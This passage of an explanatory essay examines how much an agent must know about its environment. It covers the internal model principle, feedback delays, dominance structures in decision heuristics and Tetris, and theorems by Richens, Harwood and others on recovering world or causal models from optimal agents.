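A thermostat contains a sensor and a switch. The rule that the heater adds a degree each minute is part of an observer's description, and Virgo and colleagues stress that models are something an observer attributes to a system. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one unchanging belief to it. They call such a model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Conant and Ashby inferred that engineers should always begin by building a model of the system. Virgo and colleagues reject that advice because their theorem holds for regulators whose models are trivial.

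### The integrator in a thermostat

The *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, is a more demanding result from control engineering. It concerns linear control systems that must completely eliminate error despite a certain class of disturbances, even if the system's properties change slightly. The principle is that the controller's feedback loop must contain a mechanism that could generate disturbances of that class.

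A heater with adjustable power shows what this means. The room should be at 20 degrees, it is 10 degrees outside, and the room loses 100 watts for each degree of difference, so it needs 1,000 watts. Suppose the controller supplies 500 watts for each degree by which the room is too cold. With an error of E degrees, supply matches loss when

500E = 100(10 − E)

This gives E = 1.67, so the room stays at about 18.3 degrees. It can't get warmer, because without an error the heater would get no power.

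An *integrator* solves the problem by adding up the error over time and supplying extra power in proportion to the total. The total keeps growing while the room is too cold. It can settle only when the error is zero, and by then the integrator alone is supplying the necessary 1,000 watts. If an open window raises the loss to 150 watts per degree, the total grows again until the heater supplies 1,500 watts. A heater fixed at 1,000 watts would also have eliminated the original error, but it would not have corrected the one caused by the window, which is why the principle requires control to keep working after small changes.

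An integrator I keeps its value when its input is zero (dI/dt = 0), and a constant disturbance D obeys the same equation (dD/dt = 0). The integrator models the disturbance only in the sense that they share this equation. Its value tracks the power needed to offset the heat loss, so it is a represented state, but it doesn't distinguish an open window from a cold day and can't be used to forecast tomorrow's temperature.

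The model becomes inadequate when the disturbance starts to change. If the temperature outside falls by 2 degrees an hour, the power needed rises by 200 watts an hour. Suppose the integrator adds 400 watts an hour for each degree of error. The room then settles half a degree too cold and stays there for as long as the weather keeps cooling at that rate. A second integrator that added up the output of the first would eliminate this error, because the pair could produce a steadily rising output even when the error was zero. The controller would need an oscillator with a period of 24 hours to cancel a daily cycle of warm and cold completely. The principle therefore links perfect control to knowledge of how disturbances change, but a controller doesn't need that knowledge if the household tolerates an error of half a degree.

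Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that this principle and the good regulator theorem define "model" so loosely that systems without one qualify. In his view, a model must make predictions that represent variables in the system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. This is close to a planning model, and neither result shows that a good controller must have one.

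### When feedback can replace prediction

Delay sets the clearest limit on feedback. Suppose an agent reduces its error E at a rate proportional to the error τ seconds ago:

dE/dt = −kE(t − τ)

The agent overshoots if kτ is greater than about 0.37, and its swings grow without limit if it is greater than about 1.57. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, roughly a person's reaction time, removing nine-tenths of an error without overshooting takes at least about 0.8 seconds. An outfielder has about 3 seconds, enough for several corrections. The catcher behind the batter has a fraction of a second and must start moving before feedback can help much.

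Belousov and colleagues found the same dependence when they varied their simulated catcher's reaction time and the randomness of the ball's flight. The catcher turned towards the landing point and ran when the delay was long and the flight was predictable. When the flight was unpredictable, it kept looking back at the ball because its forecasts soon became unreliable, and it missed if the delay was also long. Prediction can therefore make up for slow reactions only if the environment is predictable enough.

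The agent also has to keep receiving information about its error. Aguado and López-Moliner hid the ball for the last tenth of its flight and asked people to press a button when they thought it would arrive. The timing errors were consistent with a weight of about 50% on Earth's gravity, compared with 19% while people were running with the ball in view. People relied more on what they already knew about gravity once they could no longer see the ball.

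Perfect information about an error doesn't help an agent that can't correct it in time. A fielder may see that the ball will land far behind her, but Chapman's rule doesn't include her top speed, so it doesn't determine whether she should try for the catch. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) concluded that the rule doesn't explain how people judge which balls they can catch. A fielder may therefore need a forecast to decide whether to run, even if she doesn't need one to guide her running.

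Feedback also works only if the agent can undo its errors. A robot vacuum can turn around after bumping into a chair but can't recover from rolling off the top of a staircase. Sensors on the underside of the first Roomba detected an edge before its wheels reached it, so the robot could avoid falls without predicting them. Engineers can often protect a reactive machine this way if sensors can detect a warning sign early enough for the machine to stop.

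Even under ideal conditions, a feedback controller depends on one fact about its environment, the direction in which its actions work. If a cooler replaced the heater, the thermostat would make a cold room colder. Tallying's choices reveal a similarly small amount about cities, namely which way each cue points.

Feedback cannot help with the either-or goals that Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues relies on, because the robot has to choose between the alternatives with its first move, before it has seen the result of any try.

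## Whether the environment makes most decisions easy

An agent that must choose before seeing any results can't rely on feedback, but it may still need very little knowledge if one option is plainly better than the others. How often so little knowledge is enough depends on the environment and on how closely a simple rule's choices match those of a fuller calculation.

### Three structures that settle a choice

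Suppose an agent chooses between options A and B by comparing them on k cues. A *linear rule* gives each cue a weight and looks at the sum

w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + … + wₖΔxₖ

where Δxᵢ is A's value on cue i minus B's. It chooses A if the sum is positive, B if it is negative, and tosses a coin if it is zero. To keep things simple, reverse any cue that counts against an option, so that all the weights are positive, and number the cues from the largest weight to the smallest.

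A has *simple dominance* over B if every Δxᵢ is zero or positive and at least one is positive. No term in the sum is then negative, so the linear rule chooses A whatever the weights are. Tallying also chooses A, as does take-the-best with any cue order, because no cue favours B. The agent therefore needs to know only the direction of each cue.

*Cumulative dominance* requires less of the options but more of the agent, which must also know the order of the weights. The running totals Δx₁, Δx₁ + Δx₂ and so on must all be zero or positive, with at least one positive. Imagine two piles of US coins. Pile A has 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins, and pile B has 3, 5 and 1. B has more fifty-cent coins, so A doesn't simply dominate it. But A is ahead on every running total, with 6 against 3, 10 against 8 and 12 against 9. For three cues, the linear rule's sum equals

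(w₁ − w₂)Δx₁ + (w₂ − w₃)(Δx₁ + Δx₂) + w₃(Δx₁ + Δx₂ + Δx₃)

For the coins this is 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 3, or $2.60, which is the difference between $8.20 and $5.60. Because the weights are in descending order, no term can be negative, and A would be worth more in any currency that ranked the three coins the same way. The first cue on which the options differ also gives the first nonzero running total, so take-the-best agrees. Tallying, which here counts coins, uses the last running total, so it also agrees unless there is a tie.

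The third structure concerns yes-or-no cues, for which each Δxᵢ is 1, 0 or −1. Suppose the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Each is larger than all the later ones put together:

wᵢ > wᵢ₊₁ + … + wₖ

If the first cue favours A and the other three favour B, the linear rule still chooses A, because the first cue's weight of 1 exceeds the others' combined weight of 0.875. Tallying would choose B by three cues to one. With these weights, later cues can never outweigh the first one that separates the options, so take-the-best always agrees with the linear rule if it uses the same cue order.

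Weights like these are called noncompensatory. *Noncompensation* is a looser condition, which holds for a single decision when the first separating cue gives the same answer as the whole sum. It often holds with other weights too. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the later cues outweigh the first only when the second and third both oppose it and the fourth doesn't support it.

### How common they are

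Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, looked for these structures in 51 datasets on subjects from ecology to sport. Each dataset had between 12 and 601 objects with 3 to 21 attributes, and the task was to pick which of two objects scored higher on some quantity. Şimşek fitted the linear rule with elastic net regression, which combines the ridge penalty on large weights with one that can set weights to exactly zero. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the learning data as a test, set the penalties' strength. On objects not used for fitting, the rule was right in 79% of comparisons on average, and in 74% after Şimşek split the numeric attributes at the median to make yes-or-no cues.

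The table gives the average share of pairs with each structure. The last column, for comparison, is calculated assuming four yes-or-no cues with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, where a separate coin toss decides each cue for each option.

| Structure | Numeric data | Yes-or-no data | Four coin-toss cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple dominance | 25% | 51% | 57% |
| Cumulative dominance | 58% | 87% | 92% |
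| Noncompensation | 83% | 93% | 94% |

Only 17% of the linear rules fitted to yes-or-no data had noncompensatory weights, so the high figure for noncompensation comes mostly from decisions in which the later cues could have reversed the first cue's choice but didn't. A rule that used one cue at a time, in the linear rule's order, was on average 93.5% as accurate as the linear rule with numeric data and 97.6% as accurate with yes-or-no data, and in a few datasets it was more accurate.

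The coin-toss column makes the yes-or-no results less surprising, because that imaginary environment has slightly more of each structure than the real data even though nobody designed it to suit simple rules. With six coin-toss cues, simple dominance falls to 34% and cumulative dominance to 82%, so the real averages lie between the figures for four cues and six. Much of the agreement may therefore come from the arithmetic of adding up a few coarse cues rather than from any special fit between simple rules and natural environments, though an agent can exploit it either way.

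A heuristic that always agrees with the linear rule is also only as accurate as that rule. In the hardest datasets the linear rule was right about 55% of the time, so a coin toss would be about 90% as accurate. Even on the average yes-or-no dataset, a coin toss would be 68% as accurate as the linear rule, so figures in the nineties are less impressive than they look. Şimşek also did not test a heuristic that had to find its own cue order. According to the paper, its results show that heuristics can succeed by imitating the linear rule, "but not that they necessarily do so".

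More flexible methods beat the simple rules, though usually by little on data of this kind. *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) compared the simple rules with random forests and support vector machines on 56 datasets and found that the rules were, on average, only a few percentage points behind the best algorithm. Knauer, Grimm and Rodner (2024), in *PMLBmini*, used 44 tables of at most 500 rows and found that deep networks and automated machine-learning systems often did little better than logistic regression, which is a linear method. A linear rule is therefore a reasonable standard for small tables, although the version of TabPFN published in 2025 may have widened the gap.

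### Learning which way the cues point

If dominance settles most choices, an agent could do well after learning little more than the cues' directions. Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, worked out how quickly it could learn them. If a cue is right in 80% of the comparisons it separates, an agent that has seen one such comparison has an 80% chance of knowing the correct direction. It will then decide the next case correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. Going by the majority of three comparisons raises this to 0.74, and using five raises it to 0.77. The maximum is 0.80, the accuracy of the cue itself. Weaker cues take longer to learn, but getting their direction wrong also reduces accuracy less.

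Şimşek and Buckmann then tested several methods on 63 datasets. When the methods learned from half the objects, logistic regression was right 74.7% of the time, decision trees 74.6%, take-the-best 74.3%, the single best cue 73.4% and tallying 72.5%. When they learned from very few comparisons, tallying did best. In 57 of the datasets, ranking cues by validity, as take-the-best does, was never worse than ranking them greedily, even though the greedy ranking accounts for overlap between cues.

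A reviewer of *Learning From Small Samples* objected that logistic regression and untuned decision trees were weak benchmarks. In a reply published with the reviews, Şimşek and Buckmann reported repeating the analysis with support vector machines. Tallying, which uses only the direction of each cue, did better on average only with samples of up to seven comparisons, and in some datasets the support vector machine did better at every sample size.

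### Tetris

These were all one-off choices, whereas in the video game Tetris a badly placed piece stays on the board and gets in the way of later ones. Pieces of four squares fall one at a time, and the player chooses how to rotate each one and where to drop it. Complete rows disappear, and the game ends when there is no room for the next piece. The usual board has about 7 × 2²⁰⁰ states (Algorta and Şimşek, 2017, *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning*).

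Most Tetris programs score every possible placement with a weighted sum of features and choose the highest. Pierre Dellacherie, who called himself an average player, tuned one by hand:

score = −4 × holes − wells − row transitions − column transitions − landing height + eroded cells

Holes are empty squares with full ones above them, wells are narrow gaps between columns, and transitions are changes from full to empty along a row or column. The last feature rewards pieces that help complete rows. Five of the six weights are the same size, so the rule is close to tallying. It still cleared an average of 660,000 rows per game.

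Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal (2016), in *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris*, looked for the three structures in BCTS, a stronger program that uses eight features. The median number of possible placements is 17. Discarding every placement that another one simply dominates reduces the median to 3, and cumulative dominance reduces it to 1. Suppose one placement leaves no new hole and lands at height 3, another leaves one new hole and lands at height 2, and the two are otherwise equal. Neither simply dominates the other. But if the player knows that a hole is worse than an extra row of height, the running totals of the first placement's advantage are 1 and 0, so it cumulatively dominates the second.

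In a published review of *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris*, a reviewer asked whether any linear function with random weights and features would behave the same way. For simple dominance, the answer seems to be no. If eight features varied independently and never tied, simple dominance would leave about 16 of the 17 placements on average. If the features were independent but each had only two equally likely values, it would leave about seven. In Tetris it leaves three, probably because the features tend to agree. For example, a piece that covers a hole usually also increases the number of column transitions and the number of rows with holes. Unlike in the yes-or-no datasets, the environment and the chosen features make the decision easier than chance would.

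In Tetris, ranking placements may also be easier than predicting how well each will turn out. Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer (2013) observed that methods relying almost entirely on estimates of future reward had done poorly at the game, while methods that searched directly for a policy had scored best.

### What someone had to supply

The directions of eight features and their order of importance allow 2⁸ × 8!, or about 10 million, combinations, so a player could store the right one in 24 bits. This count leaves out the features themselves, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that competence in a huge environment requires almost no knowledge of it.

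People chose those features, and their choice greatly affected performance. In Algorta and Şimşek's history of the game, a 1996 program that used only the number of holes and the height of the tallest column cleared about 30 rows on a slightly smaller board. BCTS cleared 35 million with Dellacherie's six features and two more, though better tuning explains some of the difference. Another reviewer of the 2016 study worried that it showed only that good features make sequential decisions easy, which would surprise nobody. The objection is a fair one, because choosing to count holes already takes some knowledge of their long-run effect. A hole does no harm when it appears but later prevents rows from being completed.

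An agent must also be given the directions or learn them. In *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris* (Lichtenberg and Şimşek, 2019), a learning program took them from BCTS and used both kinds of dominance to discard placements. It also pulled its weights towards equality, as a prior that favours tallying would. After learning from only three decisions, it cleared an average of more than 1,000 rows per game on a 10 × 10 board. But for each of those decisions, it had simulated up to 2,380 moves to find out which placement worked best.

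In a second paper, *Iterative Policy-Space Expansion in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Lichtenberg and Şimşek withheld the directions and were surprised by how much more slowly the same kind of program learned. They then had it learn the directions first and the sizes of the weights afterwards, and it soon performed nearly as well as the program that had been given the directions. In one run, it took about 36 decisions to find all eight directions, with up to 3,400 simulated moves per decision. A handful of comparisons had been enough in the datasets, where the learner was told which object scored higher, but in Tetris it has to estimate which placement was right by playing on from each one.

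The finished player also needs a model, because to count the holes a placement would leave, it has to work out what the board will look like afterwards. It compares these predicted results before acting, so it has a planning model, though one that looks only one move ahead and that programmers copied from the rules of the game. It does not forecast the next piece, which is the only random part of the transition function in the usual version. An observer could learn from its choices how pieces land and rows disappear, but little about how often each piece comes. Tetris is therefore good evidence that an agent can play well without searching far ahead, but poor evidence that it can do so without predicting anything.

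### Where a good choice has no simple signature

Changing the scoring is enough to make Tetris harder for these rules. Many versions give the most points for clearing four rows at once, which a player does by building a deep well and waiting for the long straight piece. Dellacherie's formula penalizes wells, but under this scoring the player sometimes needs one, so a filter that treats wells as bad would sometimes discard the best move. Algorta and Şimşek think a linear function is probably not the best choice for this version, and suggest that programs learn sub-goals such as preparing the well.

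This problem is clearest when steps interact. Suppose a corridor light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. An agent that considers each switch separately can't tell which of two corridors is lit, because when a given switch is up, the light is on in half the cases and off in the other half. A linear rule does no better than chance, and neither does a one-cue rule, even if the two rules agree on every pair of corridors.

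The delivery robot faces a milder conflict in the storeroom. One door leads straight to the office but sticks, and the other opens more reliably but leads through the lab, so neither dominates. A rule that checks directness first always tries the sticking door, and one that checks reliability first always goes through the lab. Both routes take 2.25 moves on average when the sticking door has a 44% chance of opening. The direct route is better above that chance and the lab route is better below it, so neither rule is right in both cases.

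Long delays make the directions hard to learn. Lichtenberg and Şimşek's programs judged a placement by the rows cleared in the next ten simulated moves. This works for holes, which soon get in the way, but a feature whose effects appeared only after the tenth move would look irrelevant. The simulations could run longer, but they would need more computation and their results would vary more at random.

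A trap can make the dominant option the wrong choice even when the direction of every feature is right. A corridor might be shorter, wider and better lit than the alternative but end in a lift the robot can't leave. It dominates on all three features, so every rule in this family sends the robot in. Adding the feature "the robot can get back" would solve the problem, but somebody has to know where the corridor leads to fill in its value.

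*Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) formally analyses which features are enough to choose the first move in a game of several steps. It works backwards from the final payoffs, assuming that the agent always makes its best move and the environment always makes the move that is worst for the agent. Once this calculation has identified the best first moves in every state, finding which features matter is the same problem as for a one-off choice. The difficulty of a sequential task can therefore lie in working out what the features are worth rather than in applying the decision rule.

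How many sequential tasks resemble Tetris is an empirical question. Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal doubt that Tetris is unique or even rare in having these structures. They found simple dominance in backgammon too, also with features designed by people. The sequential experiments in the two 2019 papers again used Tetris, so they don't test whether other tasks share these structures. In a stricter test, researchers would choose the features before anyone knew how to play a game well, then count how often dominance picked the strongest players' moves.

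## How much a narrow or short-sighted agent must know

A Tetris program that scores each placement pursues a single goal and looks one move ahead. Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues shows that a world model can be recovered from an agent that succeeds at goals with many steps, but it gives no useful bound for an agent whose goals have only one step. Either such agents don't need a world model, or the proof is too weak to recover the one they have. A second theorem in the same paper settles which is true.

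### Goals that end with the next move

Theorem 2 concerns *myopic* agents, whose goals depend only on the state that follows their next action. "Be out of the storeroom after one move" is a myopic goal. If g is the set of acceptable next states, the best action maximizes P(s′ ∈ g | s, a). Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent picks this action for every starting state and every g, its choices put no limit on any transition probability, so each could still be anything from 0 to 1.

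The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every action is then optimal for every myopic goal, so anything the agent does is consistent with this environment, whatever the probabilities of those effects.

The choices still show which action is better. Suppose the storeroom's left door opens with probability p and its right door with probability q, and the robot goes left when told to leave the room in one move. An observer learns that p is at least as large as q. This rules out half the possible pairs by area, but each probability could still be anything from 0 to 1. If she initially considered all pairs equally likely, her estimate of p rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and her estimate of q falls to 1/3. Richens and colleagues write that no procedure can even partially determine the transition probabilities from a myopic policy. That is true of each probability taken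 alone, but the policy does narrow down which pairs are possible.

The proof uses exact ties, but the result would hold without them. Suppose the robot's action has its usual effect only one time in a hundred, and otherwise chance decides the next room, whatever the robot does. Every comparison between two actions would come out the same way as before, with a hundredth of the margin, but the probabilities themselves could be almost anything. The theorem does require an observer who initially knows none of the probabilities. If she already knew that the right door opens four times in ten, she could infer from the robot's choice that p is at least 0.4.

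A myopic agent could succeed by storing the best action for each state and goal. That takes 18 entries for the three-room floor, which has six useful goals per room. With 20 states it takes about 21 million entries. The transition function for 20 states and five actions has only 1,900 free probabilities (20 × 5 × 19, because the last probability in each row follows from the others). An agent that had to handle every myopic goal in such an environment could therefore save much memory by storing a model, even though the theorem shows that it doesn't have to.

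### Why a long horizon isn't enough

In the environment with identical actions, nothing the robot does can change its chance of passing through a particular sequence of rooms. Every policy is therefore optimal for every goal that mentions only rooms, whether the goal is myopic or a long one such as "reach the office, then the lab, then the office again".

Theorem 1 avoids this problem because its goals also specify actions. Both alternatives require the robot to try the same door, so it has to compare the chance that the door opens with the chance that it stays shut. A goal with a single try, at a depth of three, is enough to show whether the door opens more or less than half the time. With a myopic goal, the robot can only compare one door with another, which doesn't determine the probability that either opens.

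For these longer goals, the counterexample depends on exact ties between policies. Such ties almost never occur in an environment chosen at random, so an agent's choices might still reveal a lot about a typical environment.

### One reward, any horizon

Harwood and colleagues calculate how much. Their agent has a single reward function, which gives each state a fixed reward and doesn't give them all the same one. The agent sees the current state, has no memory and always makes the same choice in the same state. With n states and m actions, it has mⁿ possible policies. The observer initially considers every possible transition function equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal. She gains exactly

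n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment.

The proof first shows that almost every environment has just one optimal policy. The difference between two policies' rewards is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is either zero everywhere or nonzero almost everywhere.

The second step is a symmetry argument. Two policies for the delivery robot might differ only in the storeroom, where one goes left and the other right. Swapping the effects of the storeroom's two doors gives a new floor, on which the second policy moves the robot exactly as the first did on the old one, so the second is optimal on the new floor whenever the first was optimal on the old one. Swapping the doors again restores the original floor, so the floors pair off, and each policy is optimal on an equal share of them. The same argument works for any two policies if the swap covers every room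 in which they differ. The mⁿ policies therefore divide the possible environments into equal parts, and finding the right part takes log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits.

For 20 states and five actions, this comes to 20 × 2.32, or about 46 bits. Learning one independent yes-or-no fact about each of the 1,900 free probabilities would take 1,900 bits.

The figure is n log₂ m bits for every reward function, discount rate and horizon. Even an agent that maximizes only its next reward conveys this much, as long as it might start in any state.

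The number of bits is also the same for every policy, including one that always takes the same action. On the delivery robot's floor, the policy that keeps the robot in the office as much as possible (53% of the time) is to go left in every room. This policy carries three bits, like the other seven. In the larger environment, a machine with its lever stuck on one action would carry 46 bits if that action happened to be best everywhere, though it would need no sensors or memory. The observer gets her information from being told that the policy is optimal, so she would learn nothing about the doors from a robot that always went left because of a fault.

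Harwood and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the implicit world model that optimal behaviour needs, while making no claim about what form it takes. This description fits the process that produced the agent better than it fits the agent itself. A training process that finds the optimal policy in any environment has to single out one of 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, policies, so on average it must get 46 bits of information from the environment. The resulting policy may still be as simple as always taking the same action, so the number can't support a claim about the internal structure of a particular agent.

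Harwood and colleagues prove that the result holds for any smooth prior, uniform or not, that stays the same when the actions are relabelled, and that n log₂ m is the maximum for any prior. But a prior has this symmetry only if the observer has no idea what each action does, and people usually know that a brake slows a car. If the observer already thinks, for each of the three rooms separately, that left is the best choice with probability 0.9, then learning that "always left" is optimal gives her about 0.5 bits, and learning the optimal policy gives her 1.4 bits on average instead of three.

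### Models that are right only about what matters

An agent can also plan with a model that gets much of its environment wrong. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity should model only what affects its estimates of value. Planners calculate those estimates with the Bellman update, which values an action at

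expected reward + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of the next state, γ discounts future rewards, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Two models are *value equivalent* for a chosen set of policies and value functions if they always produce the same updates.

Suppose the storeroom is worth 0 to the robot, the lab 0.5 and the office 1. Going left from the storeroom always leads to the lab, so the expected value of the next room is 0.5. A model that predicts an equal chance of the storeroom or the office also gives 0.5. The model has the wrong probability for all three rooms, but with these values the error doesn't change the update.

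Grimm and colleagues think this principle explains the success of several programs, including MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that MuZero's training checks the model's predictions of rewards, values and policies, but never of the next state. The survey adds that a model can be good enough for a limited set of policies and values yet useless for simulating the environment. So MuZero has a planning model, but not necessarily a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense. *VPFlow* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that have to reach many goals, by letting the model predict any state with the same value as the true one.

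*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a model written as program code was accurate to within a billionth everywhere its testers looked but left out one rule that the tests didn't cover. An agent planning with this model earned almost none of the available reward.

### How extra goals remove the freedom

A value-equivalent model can be wrong about less when the agent has more goals. If the robot must sometimes deliver to the lab, a second set of values might give the lab 1 and the other rooms 0. Going left from the storeroom is then worth 1, but the coin-toss model predicts 0. Each row of the robot's table has two free probabilities, so these two sets of values are enough to determine them all.

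*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) works out how many goals are generally enough to recover a model of the environment from an agent's learned values. The method adjusts a candidate model until its Bellman updates reproduce the agent's values for each state, action and goal. If the environment involves no chance, one goal is enough, provided that its rewards give every state a different value. The goal of leaving a maze doesn't qualify, because two squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value. If the environment involves chance, as many goals as there are states will suffice, provided that the values for each goal aren't determined by those for the others.

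In practice, fewer goals can be enough. Letcher and colleagues tested three versions of FourRooms, a grid of connected rooms. They recovered the transitions almost perfectly with one goal when moves were deterministic, four when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when it could teleport. They also used only four goals to train an agent to move a simulated robot arm to set positions, then extracted a model from the agent's values. Policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal at reaching target speeds, a task the original agent had never practised. The agent was model-free, so it had learned much more about the arm than its own behaviour required.

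This method requires the agent's learned values, which contain more information than its choices do. When all actions have the same effects, the choices provide no information about the transition probabilities, but the values still depend on them.

### Models that cover only some actions

The partial models of Khetarpal and colleagues cover only a state's *affordances*, the actions that reliably have their intended result there. For example, picking up a block is an affordance when the gripper is next to the block and nothing is on top of it. Suppose an agent falls short of the best possible chance of success by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of tasks, at depths up to 100. Their bound then gives at most a 3% chance that a recovered probability for an afforded action is wrong by more than about 0.11.

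An agent can shorten its search by considering only the actions in its partial model. If only one sequence of six actions solves a task, guessing among 20 actions at each step takes 64 million attempts on average, while guessing among five takes 15,625. But the search never succeeds if the five don't include a necessary action, so Khetarpal and colleagues let the agent occasionally try an action outside the partial model.

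One test of the idea used a simulated table, where a robot had to move blocks close together. A language model predicted the results of actions, and the search could run only four simulations. With three blocks, the search never found a rewarding state using the full model. Using the partial model, it found one after 2.75 simulations on average, and the robot finished in five steps. With five blocks, the robot earned an average reward of 1.56 using the partial model and 0.79 using the full one. With seven, the figures were 0.21 and −0.84, though results for the partial model varied widely over the four runs.

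The same language model made the predictions in both conditions, so the experiment shows the benefit of searching fewer actions rather than of knowing less. An agent also needs knowledge to decide which actions to leave out. In another test, the robot failed badly when it had a perfect simulator but an unreliable list of afforded actions.

### How the requirement grows

What an agent must know depends on how many goals it has, what kind they are, how far ahead they reach, and how much failure is acceptable.

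| What the agent does | What its success fixes |
|---|---|
| Picks the best action for any goal about the next state | Which action is better for each goal, but no limit on any single probability |
| Maximizes one reward over any horizon | At most n log₂ m bits |
| Learns exact values for several different goals | One more equation about each action's results for each independent goal, until nothing is left to fix |
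| Chooses well between either-or goals that name actions | Every transition probability, more precisely at greater depth |

A longer horizon helps only with the right goals, and it adds no bits when the agent has one reward. With the either-or goals of Theorem 1, the error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the depth, so cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times the depth. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half, the simpler goals in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* improve this rate to log n/n, so the same reduction takes only somewhat more than ten times the depth.

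A narrow agent needs to know less, sometimes much less, if some failure is tolerable. Going left everywhere keeps the delivery robot in the office 53% of the time, but four of the other seven policies keep it there 50% of the time, a regret of 5%. If that regret is acceptable, a robot that picks one of the eight policies at random will do well enough five times out of eight. Greater depth can offset a fixed failure rate when the goals are either-or, but not when there is a single reward.

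## Whether simple rules survive change and opponents

An agent that maximizes one reward in a fixed environment may need to know very little about that environment, but it may need to know much more if it must still do well when the environment changes. Researchers call a change between learning and use a *distribution shift*. Such a shift can also be a reason not to use a model, since a model learned from the past may be wrong about the present.

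### Adapting to announced changes

Suppose the delivery robot decides each morning whether to take a parcel to the lab. It gains a point if somebody is there to receive it, loses a point if the lab is empty, and scores nothing if it stays put. A lamp over the lab door is on 30% of the time. Somebody is in the lab 90% of the time when the lamp is on and hardly ever when it is off, so the lab is occupied about 30% of the time overall. The robot does well by going whenever the lamp is on.

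That rule could work because staff switch the lamp on when they arrive, or because the lamp signals that the lab is open, which brings them in. One morning the caretaker announces that he has switched the lamp on himself. If staff normally switch it on, the chance that somebody is there is still 30%, and the robot should stay. If the lamp brings the staff in, the chance is 90%, and the robot should go. The robot can't have learned which is true by watching the lamp and the lab on ordinary days, because on those days the figures are the same in both cases.

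Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate *causal model*. Such a model specifies which variables directly influence which others, and how likely each value of a variable is given its direct causes. It can therefore predict the effect of an *intervention*, a change made to a variable from outside, like the caretaker's change to the lamp. The model can be recovered from the agent, but the agent does not necessarily consult it.

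The theorem assumes that the environment consists of variables with finitely many values, including every common cause. The agent makes one decision, which affects its reward but not the environment, and no single decision is best in all circumstances. The agent must do well after any intervention that fixes or shifts a variable without reference to the others, even a variable it can't see, and after any random mixture of such interventions. It is told what has changed but gets no practice under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment, and who must assess them without experimenting first. An agent that isn't told what has changed has a harder task, so it needs at least as much knowledge.

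Like Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues, the proof looks for the point at which the agent's choice switches. Let p be the chance that somebody is in the lab after the caretaker switches the lamp on. An observer covers the robot's camera and tells it that the caretaker will switch the lamp on with probability q, and will otherwise send somebody to the lab. The chance that somebody is there is then qp + (1 − q). The robot should go if this is more than a half, so it switches at

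q = 1 / (2(1 − p))

If the robot switches at q = 0.71, the observer can infer that p is 0.3. If the same test with the lamp forced off also gives 0.3, the lamp has no effect on the staff, so the staff must control the lamp. Richens and Everitt extend this method to every variable that affects the reward, directly or through others. It works in all but a few finely tuned environments.

Allowing some regret makes the model less accurate. If the robot's average score can be up to 0.05 points below the best possible, it could switch anywhere between 0.68 and 0.75, which puts p between 0.26 and 0.33. With that much error, a lamp that raised the chance of finding somebody from 30% to 32% might appear to have no effect. When regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it.

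Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for low regret after these changes. The same model would also work for any other goal defined on the same variables. An agent that pursues one goal through enough changes can therefore need as much knowledge as one that pursues many goals.

But the premise is as demanding as the either-or goals of Theorem 1, and few real agents will face interventions on every variable. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have learned less complete causal models. Their theorem also does not cover agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot that moves between rooms. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to these agents and to environments with several agents. It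 gives conditions under which an observer can use one robust agent's choices to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for the others.

### Changes that nobody announces

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers agents that must find out for themselves what has changed. Suppose an agent reaches the same junction in two versions of an environment, and every good action in one version is bad in the other. The agent must remember something that distinguishes the two versions, or it will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The same kind of memory is needed for Nayebi's bets in rooms that look alike.

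The paper tests this in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork, with a different destination at the end of each arm. In one version the "up" and "down" controls work normally, and in the other they are swapped. The agent's observations don't show which version it is in. A network without memory reached the right destination only 19% of the time. Always committing to an arm would have given 50%, but the network often failed to commit to either. Three networks with some memory of earlier steps succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. A simple network given a label naming the version always succeeded, but a more complex one given the same label succeeded only 78% of the time. Training difficulties may therefore explain much of the gap between the networks with memory and perfect success.

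When the networks first reached the fork, a probe of their internal activity could not identify the version. After they had tried an arm and come back, the probe identified the version at least 97% of the time in the networks with memory, but did no better than chance in the network without memory.

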